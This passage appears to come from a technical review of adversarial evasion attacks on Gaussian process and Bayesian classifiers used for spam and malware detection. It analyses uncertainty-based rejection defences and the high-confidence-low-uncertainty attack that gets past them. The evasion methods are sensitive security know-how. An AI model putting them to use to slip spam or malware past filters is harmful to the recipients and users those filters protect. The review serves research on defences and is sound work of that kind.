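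The GP appeared much harder to fool than the neural network in these attacks. On Spambase, GPFGS with a step of 0.1 cut the GP's accuracy from about 93% to 35%, while FGSM with the same step cut the neural network's to 8%. On Hidost, the GP still labelled 98.8% of the inputs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the neural network.

The transfer tests contradict this impression for Spambase. When Grosse and colleagues tested the GP on emails that FGSM had altered to fool a neural network, the GP's accuracy fell to 7%. An attacker who knows everything about the GP could use those same emails, so a worst-case attack should lower accuracy at least as much. GPFGS lowered it much less, so its results overstate how robust the GP is.

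Another reason for caution about the GPFGS results is that the published procedure always adds the signed slope, whatever the input's label, so it pushes every score in the same direction. With large steps on Spambase, accuracy levelled off at between 35% and 37% for all five classifiers tested. About 39% of the emails in the dataset are spam, so the classifiers most likely ended up labelling nearly everything as spam. That would misclassify legitimate mail but would not help spam get past the filter.

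The Hidost results also have problems. GPFGS adds fractions to features that can only be 0 or 1, so no PDF file could have the resulting vectors. Grosse and colleagues knew that such steps do not suit binary data, but tested their new attacks on every dataset rather than prejudge them. The matrix inversion also failed on the PDF data, so they computed the slopes with an approximate substitute. Inaccurate slopes may partly explain GPJM's low success rate.

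The accuracy figures also pool benign and malicious files, and the great majority are benign, so accuracy can be high even when much of the malware is missed. If all the errors were missed malware, an accuracy of 98.5% under attack would mean that a fifth of the malicious files got through, and an accuracy of 95% would mean that two thirds did.

### Withholding unusual inputs

Grosse and colleagues then tried a simple defence. They found the range that covered the central 95% of latent means for unaltered inputs, and did the same for latent variances. The classifier would give no label to any input whose mean or variance fell outside its range.

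The table shows results for inputs that an attacker crafted on another model, either a separately trained GP or a neural network. "Correct" is the percentage of inputs that the GP labelled correctly before the rule was applied, and "withheld" is the percentage that the rule set aside. The last three rows are *Carlini–Wagner attacks*, in which an optimiser searches for a very small change that fools the neural network. Each of the three uses a different measure of the change's size.

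| Attack | Crafted on | Spambase correct | Spambase withheld | Hidost correct | Hidost withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% | 8.1% | 99.2% | 11.0% |
| GPFGS, step 0.1 | GP | 35.6% | 44.6% | 98.8% | 0% |
| GPFGS, step 0.2 | GP | 35.2% | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| GPJM | GP | 39.0% | 96.6% | 67.5% | 0% |
| FGSM, step 0.01 | Neural network | 67.0% | 4.0% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| FGSM, step 0.1 | Neural network | 7.0% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 0% |
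| FGSM, step 0.2 | Neural network | 5.7% | 100% | 98.5% | 0% |
| JSMA | Neural network | 5.8% | 100% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | Neural network | 97.4% | 11.0% | 98.2% | 10.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Neural network | 71.6% | 0% | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | Neural network | 96.0% | 7.2% | – | – |

Small differences in the withheld columns mean little. A step of 0.001 barely changes an email, so the rule should withhold about the same share of emails altered this way as of unaltered ones. It withheld about 4% of the altered emails and 8.1% of the unaltered ones, which suggests that Grosse and colleagues calculated the two figures slightly differently.

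On Spambase, the rule withheld every email altered by JSMA or by an FGSM step of 0.2 or more, and nearly all of those altered by GPJM. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the defence worked reasonably well on two of the four datasets, and Spambase is evidently one of them.

The withholding rule failed against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, where the GP mislabelled 28% of the emails and the rule withheld none. It also failed against FGSM with a step of 0.1. The GP mislabelled 93% of those emails and the rule withheld only 5.9%, so at least 87% were mislabelled and not withheld. Some of these were legitimate emails labelled spam, which doesn't help a spammer. But even if every correctly labelled email and every withheld email were spam, about two thirds of the spam would still have reached the inbox.

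The rule can withhold emails that the GP classifies correctly. The GP correctly labelled every email crafted on the linear SVM with a step of 0.2, but the rule withheld them all. The attack had presumably moved the emails further into their own class and away from the training data. An operator who saw only the withheld emails would think the rule had stopped an attack, although the attack had not fooled the classifier.

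On Hidost, the rule did the opposite of what it was designed to do, withholding 11% of unaltered files but none of those altered by GPJM, JSMA or a step of 0.1 or more. Among the attacks that change whole features, as a real attacker would have to, the rule withheld files only from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, at about the same rate as unaltered files.

GPJM is the worst case on this dataset. The percentages in the table fit a total of 114 files, which would match the 23% success rate against the first GP if there were 500 attempts. A second GP mislabelled 37 of the 114, and the rule withheld none. These numbers are small, and the results do not show how many of the 37 were malicious.

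The distance claim may still have been correct for some of these attacks. Adding 0.2 to each of 1,223 features moves a file by 0.2 × √1,223 = 7.0 units. The average size of the latent mean was 0.31 for unaltered files and less than a billionth after a GPFGS step of 0.2. A mean that small implies the file has almost no correlation with any training file, so its variance must be close to the maximum.

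The rule probably missed these files for two reasons. A mean of zero is in the middle of the normal range, because malicious files have positive scores and benign files negative ones. The upper limit on the variance must also have been close to the maximum already, which would happen if more than a few per cent of ordinary files were as far from the training data as these. High variance is a useful warning only if ordinary inputs have lower variance, and a lengthscale that is too short or a small training sample could make theirs high too.

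The two digit datasets differ in the same way. For threes and eights, the latent mean averaged about 0.00000001 in absolute value, even for unaltered images. The GP labelled 94.4% of these images correctly from the sign of the latent mean, but its probabilities must have been almost exactly one half and its variance close to the maximum everywhere. The rule withheld fewer than 5% of the images under every attack.

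For ones and nines, where the scores had a normal size, the rule did much better. FGSM examples from the neural network reduced the GP's accuracy to 54% with a step of 0.3, and the rule withheld 83% of them. With a step of 0.4, it withheld all of them. The L2 attack was again an exception, as one set of its examples reduced the GP's accuracy to 57% and the rule withheld none of them.

### A direct measurement of variance

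The clearest figures on variance come from a second type of model, the *Gaussian process latent variable model* (GPLVM), which compresses inputs into a few coordinates without using the labels. A GP gives a variance for the result. Grosse and colleagues used 32 coordinates for Spambase and 6 for the other datasets, then applied an SVM to the coordinates to assign the labels.

On Spambase, the average variance was 2.3 millionths for unaltered emails. FGSM examples from the neural network raised it to 3.6 millionths with a step of 0.1, 8.6 millionths with a step of 0.2, and 49 millionths with a step of 0.4. GPJM examples raised it to about 100 millionths. The variance rises with the size of the change, as the distance claim predicts, but the rise is small at a step of 0.1, which was already enough to make the GPLVM and its SVM mislabel 79% of the emails.

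The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack lowered the average variance to 1.4 millionths, well below the figure for ordinary email. It also caused the GPLVM and its SVM to mislabel 22% of the emails. By this measure, the model was more certain about the altered emails than about ordinary ones, so an alarm that flagged high variance but let ordinary email through would have been unlikely to catch them.

On the digits, GPFGS left the average variance unchanged to four decimal places at every step size. On Hidost, GPJM raised the variance from 0.068 to 0.089, while the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on the neural network lowered it to 0.055.

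### Why the L2 attacks got through

Grosse and colleagues conjectured that L2 attacks succeed because the RBF kernel also measures L2 distance. An L2 attack tries to keep this distance as small as possible. If it changes an email by a tenth of a lengthscale, the altered email has a correlation of 0.995 with the original. The two emails then have almost the same relationship to the training data, and so almost the same variance.

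The other attacks keep a different quantity small. FGSM limits the largest change to any one feature, but it changes all 57 Spambase features, so a step of 0.1 moves the email a straight-line distance of 0.75 and a step of 0.2 moves it 1.51. The rule withheld 6% of emails at the shorter distance and 100% at the longer one. GPJM and JSMA change few features but push each one to an extreme value, which also moves the email a long way.

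The results on Spambase fit the conjecture fairly well. L0 and L-infinity examples from the same neural network left the GP more than 95% accurate, while L2 examples reduced its accuracy to 72%. But L2 examples did not always transfer. Those crafted on a network that imitated the linear SVM left the GP 95% accurate. On the digits one and nine, L2 examples from the ordinary neural network had almost no effect.

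The rule's design may also explain the zero in the withheld column. The rule flags extreme latent means, so it cannot flag one close to zero. A Carlini–Wagner attack changes an input only as much as necessary, so the result tends to sit close to the decision boundary. The average size of the latent mean was 0.64 for the L2 emails, compared with 3.47 for unaltered ones. A check for low confidence could have caught some of the L2 emails.

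One could test the conjecture by repeating the attacks on a GP whose kernel uses a different distance, such as the sum of the changes to each feature. If the conjecture is right, L2 attacks should lose some of their advantage. Grosse and colleagues derived both of their attacks for the RBF kernel and left the effect of the GP's settings to future work.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

None of these attacks was adaptive. GPFGS and GPJM use only the mean, and the other attacks were designed for models that have no latent variance. The rule's failures are therefore more informative than its successes. An attack that gets past the rule without being designed to shows a real weakness, because an attacker who knows about the rule can do at least as well. Withholding every altered email shows only that the rule stopped attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

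An attacker could avoid nearly all of the detection simply by making smaller changes, with little loss of success. On Spambase, an FGSM step of 0.2 fooled the GP on 94.3% of emails, and the rule withheld all of them. A step of 0.1 still fooled it on 93.0%, but the rule withheld only 5.9%. The attacker doesn't need to know the variance, only to suspect that large changes attract attention.

A more deliberate attacker could steer samples towards legitimate data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did this with PDF malware in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, with about 100 features that counted keywords. Their attack could only add keywords, since removing them tends to break a file. It followed the slope of the detector's score, as GPFGS does, but in many small steps.

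A linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed far more robust, but only because their scores were nearly flat across large regions, which left the attack with no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

score(x) − λ · (estimated density of benign files at x)

The density estimate is an average of kernels centred on known benign files, and λ sets its weight. With this term, the attack evaded the neural networks much more often and also did better against an SVM with an RBF kernel. The term made the attack less efficient against the linear SVM, because the attack took a less direct route.

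The extra term used by Biggio and colleagues favors altered files that are close to known benign files. A GP trained on similar files would have low latent variance near those benign files, although Biggio and colleagues did not test a GP.

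## Can an attacker evade the classifier and leave it certain?

An attacker can evade the classifier and leave it certain by altering feature vectors. In December 2018, Grosse and colleagues described an attack that makes a GP classifier confidently wrong about an input without raising the latent variance at that input. Their experiments leave open whether a spammer could do the same with a real message.

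The researchers had reason to suspect that an attack could evade the GP and leave it certain. In new tests, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack lowered the GP's variance on all four datasets, although it was designed for neural networks. The researchers also used held-out data to set new limits on the mean and variance. With these limits, the GP correctly labelled or declined to label more than 90% of the altered inputs in most tests. To check whether these results overstated the GP's robustness, they built an attack that took the limits into account.

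### The smallest change that looks certain

Grosse and colleagues call the result a *high-confidence-low-uncertainty* (HCLU) example. The attacker starts from an input x and looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂

subject to: confidence in the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95

and: σ²(x + δ) ≤ σ²(x)

An upper limit on the variance cannot stop an attack that meets the last condition, because if the original input is within the limit, the altered one is too. Smith and colleagues later kept the high-confidence requirement and also required the classifier to be confident about the original input.

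The one-feature filter shows why the two conditions are compatible. A spam message at 2 has a latent mean of 1.20 and a variance of 0.55. If the spammer moves it to 0, where the legitimate training message is, the mean becomes −1 and the variance falls to 0. The variance does not depend on the labels, so it falls near legitimate mail just as it does near known spam.

This filter is too small to reach 95% confidence anywhere; its maximum is about 91%. With a threshold of 80%, the smallest successful change moves the message from 2 to about 0.09, where the variance is below 0.01. The spammer doesn't need a larger change to meet the condition on the variance, because raising the confidence already moves the message close to the training data.

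The attacker can also compute the slope of the variance. Let β = K⁻¹k, where k again lists the covariances between x and the training inputs. For the RBF kernel,

∂σ²/∂xⱼ = −(2/ℓ²) · Σᵢ βᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) · (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)

At x = 2, this slope is +0.81, so the earlier one-step attack raised the variance by moving right from this point. Moving left lowers the variance but at first raises the score, because it approaches the known spam at 1. An attack that only follows the local slope would therefore miss the solution near 0. With 57 features, there are usually other routes that avoid such a rise in the score, and an optimiser can search for them.

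There is nearly always some change that evades the filter and leaves it certain. If the filter confidently recognises even one legitimate email that is no more unusual than the spam, the attacker could turn the spam into a copy of that email. A high success rate is therefore unsurprising by itself. The important measures are how small the change is and whether the message still works as spam.

### How small the changes were

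In a shorter, revised version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues trained each GP on 750 samples, and every attack succeeded. The confidence was often about 0.948, just under the required 0.95, presumably because the optimiser's numerical tolerance let it stop slightly short of the limit.

On Spambase, the attack changed each feature by an average of 0.008 when it kept the variance down, about a third more than the 0.006 when it ignored the variance. In the longer first version, examples optimised for confidence alone often raised the variance, so the extra change lets the attack pass a variance check.

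A mean change of 0.008 over 57 features adds up to 0.46. The straight-line distance is then between 0.06, if the attack changes every feature equally, and 0.46, if it changes only one. An FGSM step of 0.1 moves an email farther, by 0.75, and the earlier withholding rule missed most emails altered by that much.

The first version also covered Hidost, but the Hidost figures are harder to interpret. It reports an average change of 39.5 for the PDF files and calls this an L2 distance. Two vectors of 1,223 features between 0 and 1 can be at most √1,223 ≈ 35.0 apart, so either the altered vectors left that range or the figure measures something else. The paper's printed formula for L2 adds up the absolute changes, which would explain the number. If the figures were calculated that way, the average change per feature was 0.03 on Hidost and 0.01 on Spambase.

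### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot inspect the filter might train their own GP and reuse its HCLU examples against the filter. Grosse and colleagues tried this against several models, including a *Bayesian neural network* (BNN). A BNN has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, and its uncertainty depends on how much networks sampled from that distribution disagree.

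The examples transferred well to other models. On Spambase, the BNN and an ordinary neural network each labelled about 10% of them correctly, although both were more than 90% accurate on unaltered email. A linear SVM managed about 50%. On Hidost, most models were right about 1% of the time and the BNN about 5%, but these figures are weak evidence about malware because about 96% of the files in this version of the data were benign. The revised version also reports transfer to another GP.

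The BNN assigned low uncertainty to many of its mistakes and high uncertainty to some of the examples it labelled correctly. Withholding its most uncertain predictions would therefore have kept many of the mistakes and discarded some correct predictions.

Confidence did not transfer as well in the other direction, from neural networks to GPs. The Carlini–Wagner attacks have a setting that makes a neural network more confident in the wrong label. Grosse and colleagues raised it in steps from below 1 to 80, and the GP's confidence in the resulting examples did not rise consistently. An attacker would do better to develop attacks on a GP than on an ordinary neural network. With 750 training samples, a GP is easy to build, provided the attacker has similar data.

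### The withdrawal and the case against the defence

Grosse and colleagues withdrew their 2017 paper on 3 January 2019, a month after describing the HCLU attack. In the paper, they had left attackers who adapt to the defence for future research. In the withdrawal notice, they gave "Reasoning incomplete" as the reason and explained that a modified attack breaks the thresholds.

The revised 2018 paper goes further and concludes that such measures "cannot be used as a defense". The experiments support this for an attacker who knows the model and can set every feature freely. But the paper's only security dataset is Spambase, and the attack treats the features as continuous numbers and never turns the altered features back into a message.

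That matters because the changes are so small. The sizes of their attack steps suggest that Grosse and colleagues rescaled each feature so that its largest value in the dataset is 1. If so, a change of 0.008 in the frequency of "remove" is 0.06 percentage points. Adding or deleting one word in a 200-word email changes a frequency by about 0.5 points, roughly nine times as much. A message would need about 1,700 words for one word to make so small a difference. For the total number of capital letters, however, 0.008 is about 127 letters. A spammer would have to round the solution to whole words and letters, and the classifier's prediction for the rounded message might be less confident or have a higher variance.

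Spammers do not have to keep their changes as small as possible, however, as the good-word attacks showed. A determined spammer could probably meet both conditions on Spambase features by adding enough ordinary prose, although the experiments do not show this.

More training data may not help the defender either. With the kernel settings fixed, each new example can only lower the variance, so altered messages can fall in a larger region of low variance. Any gain for the defender would have to come from the mean, which should label messages in that region more accurately.

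### Could a perfect Bayesian model be immune?

Six months before the HCLU paper, Gal and Smith (2018) argued in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a good enough BNN would have no adversarial examples. Their argument is also relevant to GPs, because a BNN with one hidden layer approaches a GP as that layer grows wider.

They count two kinds of input as adversarial. One lies far from the training data but still gets a confident label. The other results from a small change that turns one confident label into a different confident label. A prediction is confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε, with ε = 0.1 as a typical choice. The proof then assumes the following:

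- No training input appears with both labels.
- Every network in the Bayesian average gives each training input its correct label with probability exactly 1.
- The model treats two inputs alike whenever they differ only in ways that do not affect the label, such as a shift in the position of an object in a picture.
- Uncertainty rises fast enough away from the training data.

The model's output is continuous, so around each training input there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the last assumption applies. Gal and Smith measure uncertainty as the mutual information I between the label and the network's weights, meaning how much the label would reveal about which weights are right. I can never exceed the entropy of the prediction, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). They require I to be greater than H(ε) outside the balls, so

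H(p) ≥ I > H(ε), and therefore ε < p < 1 − ε

Every input is then either close to a training example and correctly labelled, or too uncertain to count as adversarial.

The proof is valid, but it depends mostly on the last assumption. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved such a model exists. They also note that a GP's uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all, depending on the kernel and its settings.

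The one-feature filter fails the test. We use ε = 0.2 because the filter never reaches 90% confidence at its training points. The largest ball around the spam example at 1 in which every prediction is confident has a radius of 0.09, because confidence drops quickly towards the legitimate side. A message at 2 is far outside that ball, but the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.83.

The assumption about the labels is a deeper problem for spam filtering. Different messages can have the same Spambase vector, so a spam message could have the same vector as a legitimate one. Even if the training data contains no such pair, a spammer can create one. A confident "legitimate" verdict on that vector would count as correct under the proof, because the nearest training example is legitimate, even though the recipient would get spam.

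Gal and Smith also explain that a model without the right built-in similarities can resist adversarial examples but be uncertain about most new inputs. In their example, two classes of points lie on the surfaces of two spheres, one inside the other. A BNN without built-in rotation invariance has no adversarial examples here, but it is also uncertain about almost every point outside its training data. If it treats all rotations of a point alike, one training point per sphere is enough. They concede that for real data it is very difficult to specify which changes leave the label alone. An email filter without that information could be safe only by leaving most new mail unclassified.

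### Tests of near-perfect inference

Gal and Smith tested the idea on 5,000 artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They trained a BNN with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact Bayesian answer. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 altered the label of 32% of the images, compared with 23% for random noise of the same size. The same attack altered 97% of the labels given by an ordinary network.

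*Dropout*, an approximation that takes less computation and switches off random parts of the network, did worse. It left "holes", regions far from the data where the network was wrongly certain. Gal and Smith searched for these holes and turned them into meaningless images that the network classified with confidence.

GPs with an RBF kernel have smoother uncertainty, which is one reason Grosse and colleagues studied them. But a high-confidence, low-uncertainty (HCLU) attack can still move an input towards the training data, where the variance is low because known examples are nearby. The attack doesn't need a region where the variance is wrongly low, so calculating the variance more exactly would not rule it out.

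Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested the claim that BNNs are naturally robust and rejected it. On handwritten digits, a 40-step attack cut the accuracy of an HMC-trained network from 99.3% to 0.6%, slightly below the 1.1% of an ordinary network. This is not a direct replication of Gal and Smith, because Feng and colleagues used different data and allowed larger changes. Their attack was probably also stronger, because it targeted the averaged prediction that the classifier uses, whereas Gal and Smith's followed the slope of a newly sampled network at each step.

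They then extended the attack into PGD+, which works much like HCLU. It uses 40 steps to produce a wrong label and 40 more to lower the uncertainty, within the same limit on the total change. To measure the effect, they mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, discarded the most uncertain ones in stages, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Discarding images at random would score about 50%, and a perfect detector would score 87.5%.

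Under PGD+, three approximations that take less computation than HMC scored between 18% and 29% on digits and pictures of clothing, so the networks were more certain about the attacked images than the clean ones. The HMC network, which uses near-exact inference, scored 41% on clothing but 60% on digits. The digit score is better than chance, so the network was still somewhat useful for detecting attacked digits, even though it mislabeled almost all of them. It had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger HMC networks would behave.

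Feng and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 study by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, which reported that uncertainty helps to detect altered pictures of cats and dogs. The study's code weakened the attack by applying one step of the probability calculation twice. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the wrong range and left part of the network in training mode. Once Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, the evidence that uncertainty helps with detection disappeared. They credit Grosse and colleagues with being the first to show that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection, which Grosse and colleagues did on a GP.

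### Steering the whole prediction

A more general attack appeared in June 2025. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose an entire *predictive distribution*, meaning the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible outcome. If π_A is the distribution the attacker wants and x′ the altered input, the attack solves

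minimise KL( π_A(y) ‖ π(y | x′, data) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. At each step, the attack draws an outcome from the desired distribution and a set of parameters from the model. It estimates which change to the input would make that outcome more probable, moves the input slightly in that direction, and pulls it back if it has moved too far. The method only needs to draw samples and compute gradients, so it works without a formula for the model's predictions. The main experiments still assume a white-box attacker who knows the model, its prior and its fitted distribution.

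Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regression on artificial data and on data about wine quality, building energy use and California house prices. They also attacked small BNNs for predicting wine quality or classifying digits, and an ensemble of ordinary networks. In one wine example, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. They did not test GPs or use spam or malware data.

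The attack could make a digit classifier more certain about pictures of letters, which were not in its training data. Making the classifier less certain about digits was easier, and that kind of attack could force a filter to withhold its verdicts. To pass a variance check, however, an evader needs to raise the classifier's certainty, which is the harder attack.

How much attackers needed to know about the model varied between tests. Against the wine network, attackers who did not know its architecture did almost as well as those who did. In a simpler regression test, an attacker with different training data and a different prior tried to raise the model's uncertainty without moving its average prediction, and failed at every attack size. Hiding the model may therefore offer some protection, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on.

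The method should in principle work on a GP, since a GP can also supply samples and slopes. For a two-class filter, though, the predictive distribution reduces to one number, the spam probability. Under the probit formula, a latent mean of −1.65 with almost no variance gives a spam probability of 0.05, and so does a mean of −2.33 with a variance of 1. An attacker who aimed only for that probability could end up with either. To get past a check on the latent variance, the attacker would need a separate condition like the one in the HCLU problem.

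The same group proposed defences in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025). They treat the attacker's method as unknown and train a BNN on a random mixture of attacks. On images of digits, a 50-step attack cut an undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. The network trained on the mixture was 70% accurate under attack and 97% accurate on clean images, but the mixture included some of the attacks used in the test.

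Another defence leaves training alone and, for each new input, estimates which unaltered inputs could have produced it. One version kept 81% accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean digits was only 89%. It also has to store the whole training set and compare each new input with it. Arce and colleagues tested these defences only on BNNs, using digits, wine and building energy data.

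## Do the kernel's lengthscale and a reject option make evasion harder?

A defender chooses the kernel's lengthscale and a rule for abstaining, often called a reject option, before any attack. With a short lengthscale and a strict rule, the classifier would label only inputs close to its training examples.

Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021) studied both settings in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*. They argue that a GP of this kind can be safe from evasion only if it does not generalise. In their experiments, changing the lengthscale mostly changed which attacks worked.

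### A classifier that no attacker can fool

The argument starts with a deliberately simple classifier, which uses a fixed radius r:

f(x′) = yᵢ if x′ lies within r of training example xᵢ; otherwise abstain

Grosse and colleagues assume that r is small enough that every input within r of a training example belongs to that example's class. A spammer who wants the label "legitimate" then has to bring the message within r of a legitimate training example. By assumption, every message there is legitimate, so the altered message is no longer spam and the label is correct.

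A GP behaves like this classifier if it abstains whenever the absolute value of its latent mean is below a threshold t equal to the kernel's value at distance r, and if no input has a positive covariance with two training examples at once. The second condition requires a kernel that reaches exactly zero at a finite distance, which the RBF kernel never does.

Suppose that the prior variance is 1 and the model treats labels as exact scores, as in the simplified classifier above. Under the second condition, the covariance between any two training examples is zero, so K is the identity matrix and the weights K⁻¹y are just the labels. A new input is correlated with at most one training example, so its latent mean is

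μ(x′) = k(x′, xᵢ) · yᵢ

The size of the mean is now the similarity to that one example, and a threshold t on the mean is equivalent to a limit r on the distance.

The drawback is that this filter no longer combines evidence from different training examples, so a thousand spam messages give it no more information about a new message than the nearest one does alone. Grosse and colleagues describe this as a GP that does not learn.

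### When training examples share influence

Their theorem covers the alternative. If K is not the identity matrix, several examples can influence the same score, and the GP may label inputs that lie outside every ball of radius r. To check for this, the proof looks outside the balls for the input with the highest mean:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(x′, xᵢ), subject to k(x′, xᵢ) < t for every i

where αᵢ is the weight of example i. If the maximum reaches t, the GP labels an input that is too far from every training example. The proof then repeats the search for the lowest mean, which covers the other class.

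In the one-feature filter, the legitimate message is at 0 and the spam message is at 1, so balls of radius 0.46 around them don't overlap. That radius corresponds to a threshold of 0.90 with a lengthscale of 1, or 0.18 with a lengthscale of 0.25.

| Position | Mean (variance), lengthscale 1 | Verdict | Mean (variance), lengthscale 0.25 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.20 (0.55) | Legitimate | −0.0003 (1.00) | Abstain |
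| 0 | −1.00 (0.00) | Legitimate | −1.00 (0.00) | Legitimate |
| 0.2 | −0.65 (0.01) | Abstain | −0.72 (0.47) | Legitimate |
| 0.5 | 0.00 (0.03) | Abstain | 0.00 (0.96) | Abstain |
| 2 | 1.20 (0.55) | Spam | 0.0003 (1.00) | Abstain |

With a lengthscale of 1, the filter labels the message at 2 as spam, although the nearest training example is more than twice the radius away. With a lengthscale of 0.25, the mean there falls from 1.20 to 0.0003 and the filter abstains. The shorter lengthscale loses a correct spam verdict at 2, but a spammer who overshoots the legitimate message and lands at −1 no longer gets past the filter.

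A spammer who stops at 0.2 gets past the second filter. Under the argument's assumption about the radius, this message is legitimate because it is within 0.46 of a legitimate example. If it is still spam, the assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply. As in Gal and Smith's proof, security depends on an assumption about which inputs really share a label, and Spambase features cannot guarantee that the assumption holds.

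### What the theorem leaves open

Grosse and colleagues summarise the result as "static security guarantees are opposed to learning", which is stronger than what they prove. They prove that a GP that learns *may* label inputs outside the balls, but their proof allows for a GP that learns and stays below the threshold everywhere outside them.

The loss of security can also be gradual. With a lengthscale of 0.25, the two training messages still have a covariance of 0.0003, so K is not quite the identity matrix. The region that the filter labels spam extends less than 0.0001 past the radius, compared with 0.85 at a lengthscale of 1.

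An identity covariance matrix for the training messages is also not enough by itself to make the filter reject every message far from the examples. Suppose two legitimate training messages are uncorrelated, but a message between them has a covariance of 0.3 with each. The predicted mean for that message is −0.6, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 labels it legitimate, even though it is too far from each example for either alone to justify the label. Ruling this out requires the stricter condition that no input is correlated with two examples.

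Labels outside the balls may still be correct, since classifiers are meant to generalise to unfamiliar inputs. The theorem does not estimate how many of these labels are wrong or how easily an attacker could find the wrong ones.

The radius is the bigger practical problem. *Killing Three Birds with one Gaussian Process*, an earlier preprint by Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), tested the simple classifier directly, setting its threshold from the most similar pair of training examples with opposite labels. Accuracy was close to zero on nearly every dataset, presumably because the classifier abstained almost every time. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which never abstains, was more than 98% accurate on the malware, banknote and digit data.

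The researchers concluded that the closest examples of opposite classes are much closer together than ordinary test inputs are to the training data. A radius small enough to be safe therefore excludes almost all new mail. They deleted training examples close to the other class to allow a larger radius, but accuracy did not improve. They also pointed out that the classifier is very vulnerable to poisoning, because an attacker who plants one training example controls the label of every input within the radius of it.

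More data would shrink the gaps between examples but would not always improve robustness. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied nearest-neighbour classifiers without abstention as the training set grows without limit. If the classifier uses a fixed number of neighbours, its robustness falls to zero wherever both labels can occur for the same input. It becomes robust only in the interior of regions where the input determines the label. Spambase probably includes many regions where both labels can occur.

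### How much abstention can achieve against weaker attackers

Abstention looks much better against an attacker who cannot choose the direction of the change. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) analyses an attacker who can move a feature vector any distance, but only along a random line. It proves that if a classifier must always answer, this attacker succeeds nearly half the time against at least one class, however well separated the classes are. Such a classifier assigns every point in the space to a class, so a long enough move will often end in another class's region.

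Their remedy is a nearest-neighbour rule that abstains beyond a distance τ, much like the simple classifier above. The attacker now has to pass within τ of an example from another class. With m training examples, n features and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the chance of success is at most about

m · (cτ/r)ⁿ⁻¹

where c is a constant and τ is small compared with r. If cτ/r is one half, then with 57 features and 500 examples the bound is below 10⁻¹⁴, because a random line in so many dimensions almost never passes close to a particular point.

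Spammers don't alter messages at random, though. Good-word attacks, for example, make spam resemble legitimate mail. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can move any distance in any direction always wins. Their result is more relevant to attacks that overshoot the region of legitimate mail than to those that land in it.

An early experiment on digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) supports the same conclusion. It used the fast gradient sign method to attack a shallow RBF network, which scores an input by its distance from a set of centres. The network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A confidence threshold would therefore have caught most of the errors.

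Goodfellow and colleagues also note that RBF units respond only near specific points, which makes their answers precise but leaves many valid inputs unrecognised. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) tries to reduce this problem by putting RBF units on top of a neural network, so that they measure distance between learned features. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for a two-class problem that any abstention rule that makes the classifier more robust also makes it perform worse on ordinary inputs.

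### Short and long lengthscales on spam and malware

For each dataset, Grosse and colleagues chose a short and a long lengthscale that gave similar accuracy. They added *Drebin*, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and used 233,655 of its binary features. These features all come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The classifier abstained when its latent mean was zero.

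| Dataset | Training examples | Lengthscale | Accuracy, always answering | Accuracy, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Hidost | 500 | 1.9 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Drebin | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 54.4% |
| Drebin | 750 | 1.9 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Spambase | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Spambase | 500 | 5 | 90.2% | 92.7% |

The fall on Drebin from 94% to 54.4% shows that a GP with a short lengthscale may learn little from its training data. At a lengthscale of 1.9, two apps that differ in ten features have a correlation of 0.25, but at 0.5 the correlation is only two billionths. For about 40% of the apps, the short-lengthscale GP apparently had no usable evidence and was right mainly because the default label happened to be correct. About 96% of the apps in the full collection are benign, so labelling every app benign could match or beat both GPs.

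Gaps of one or two points in the table are weak evidence. If abstentions count as errors, as the Drebin result suggests, abstaining can't raise the same model's accuracy on the same emails. Yet accuracy on Spambase rose with abstention at both lengthscales, so either the scoring or the trained models must differ between the two columns.

The rule is also very permissive. In exact arithmetic, an RBF kernel always leaves some correlation between any two inputs, so the mean is zero only when opposing examples cancel out or when it is small enough to round to zero. Taken literally, the rule would still label the message at 2 in the one-feature example, where the mean is 0.0003.

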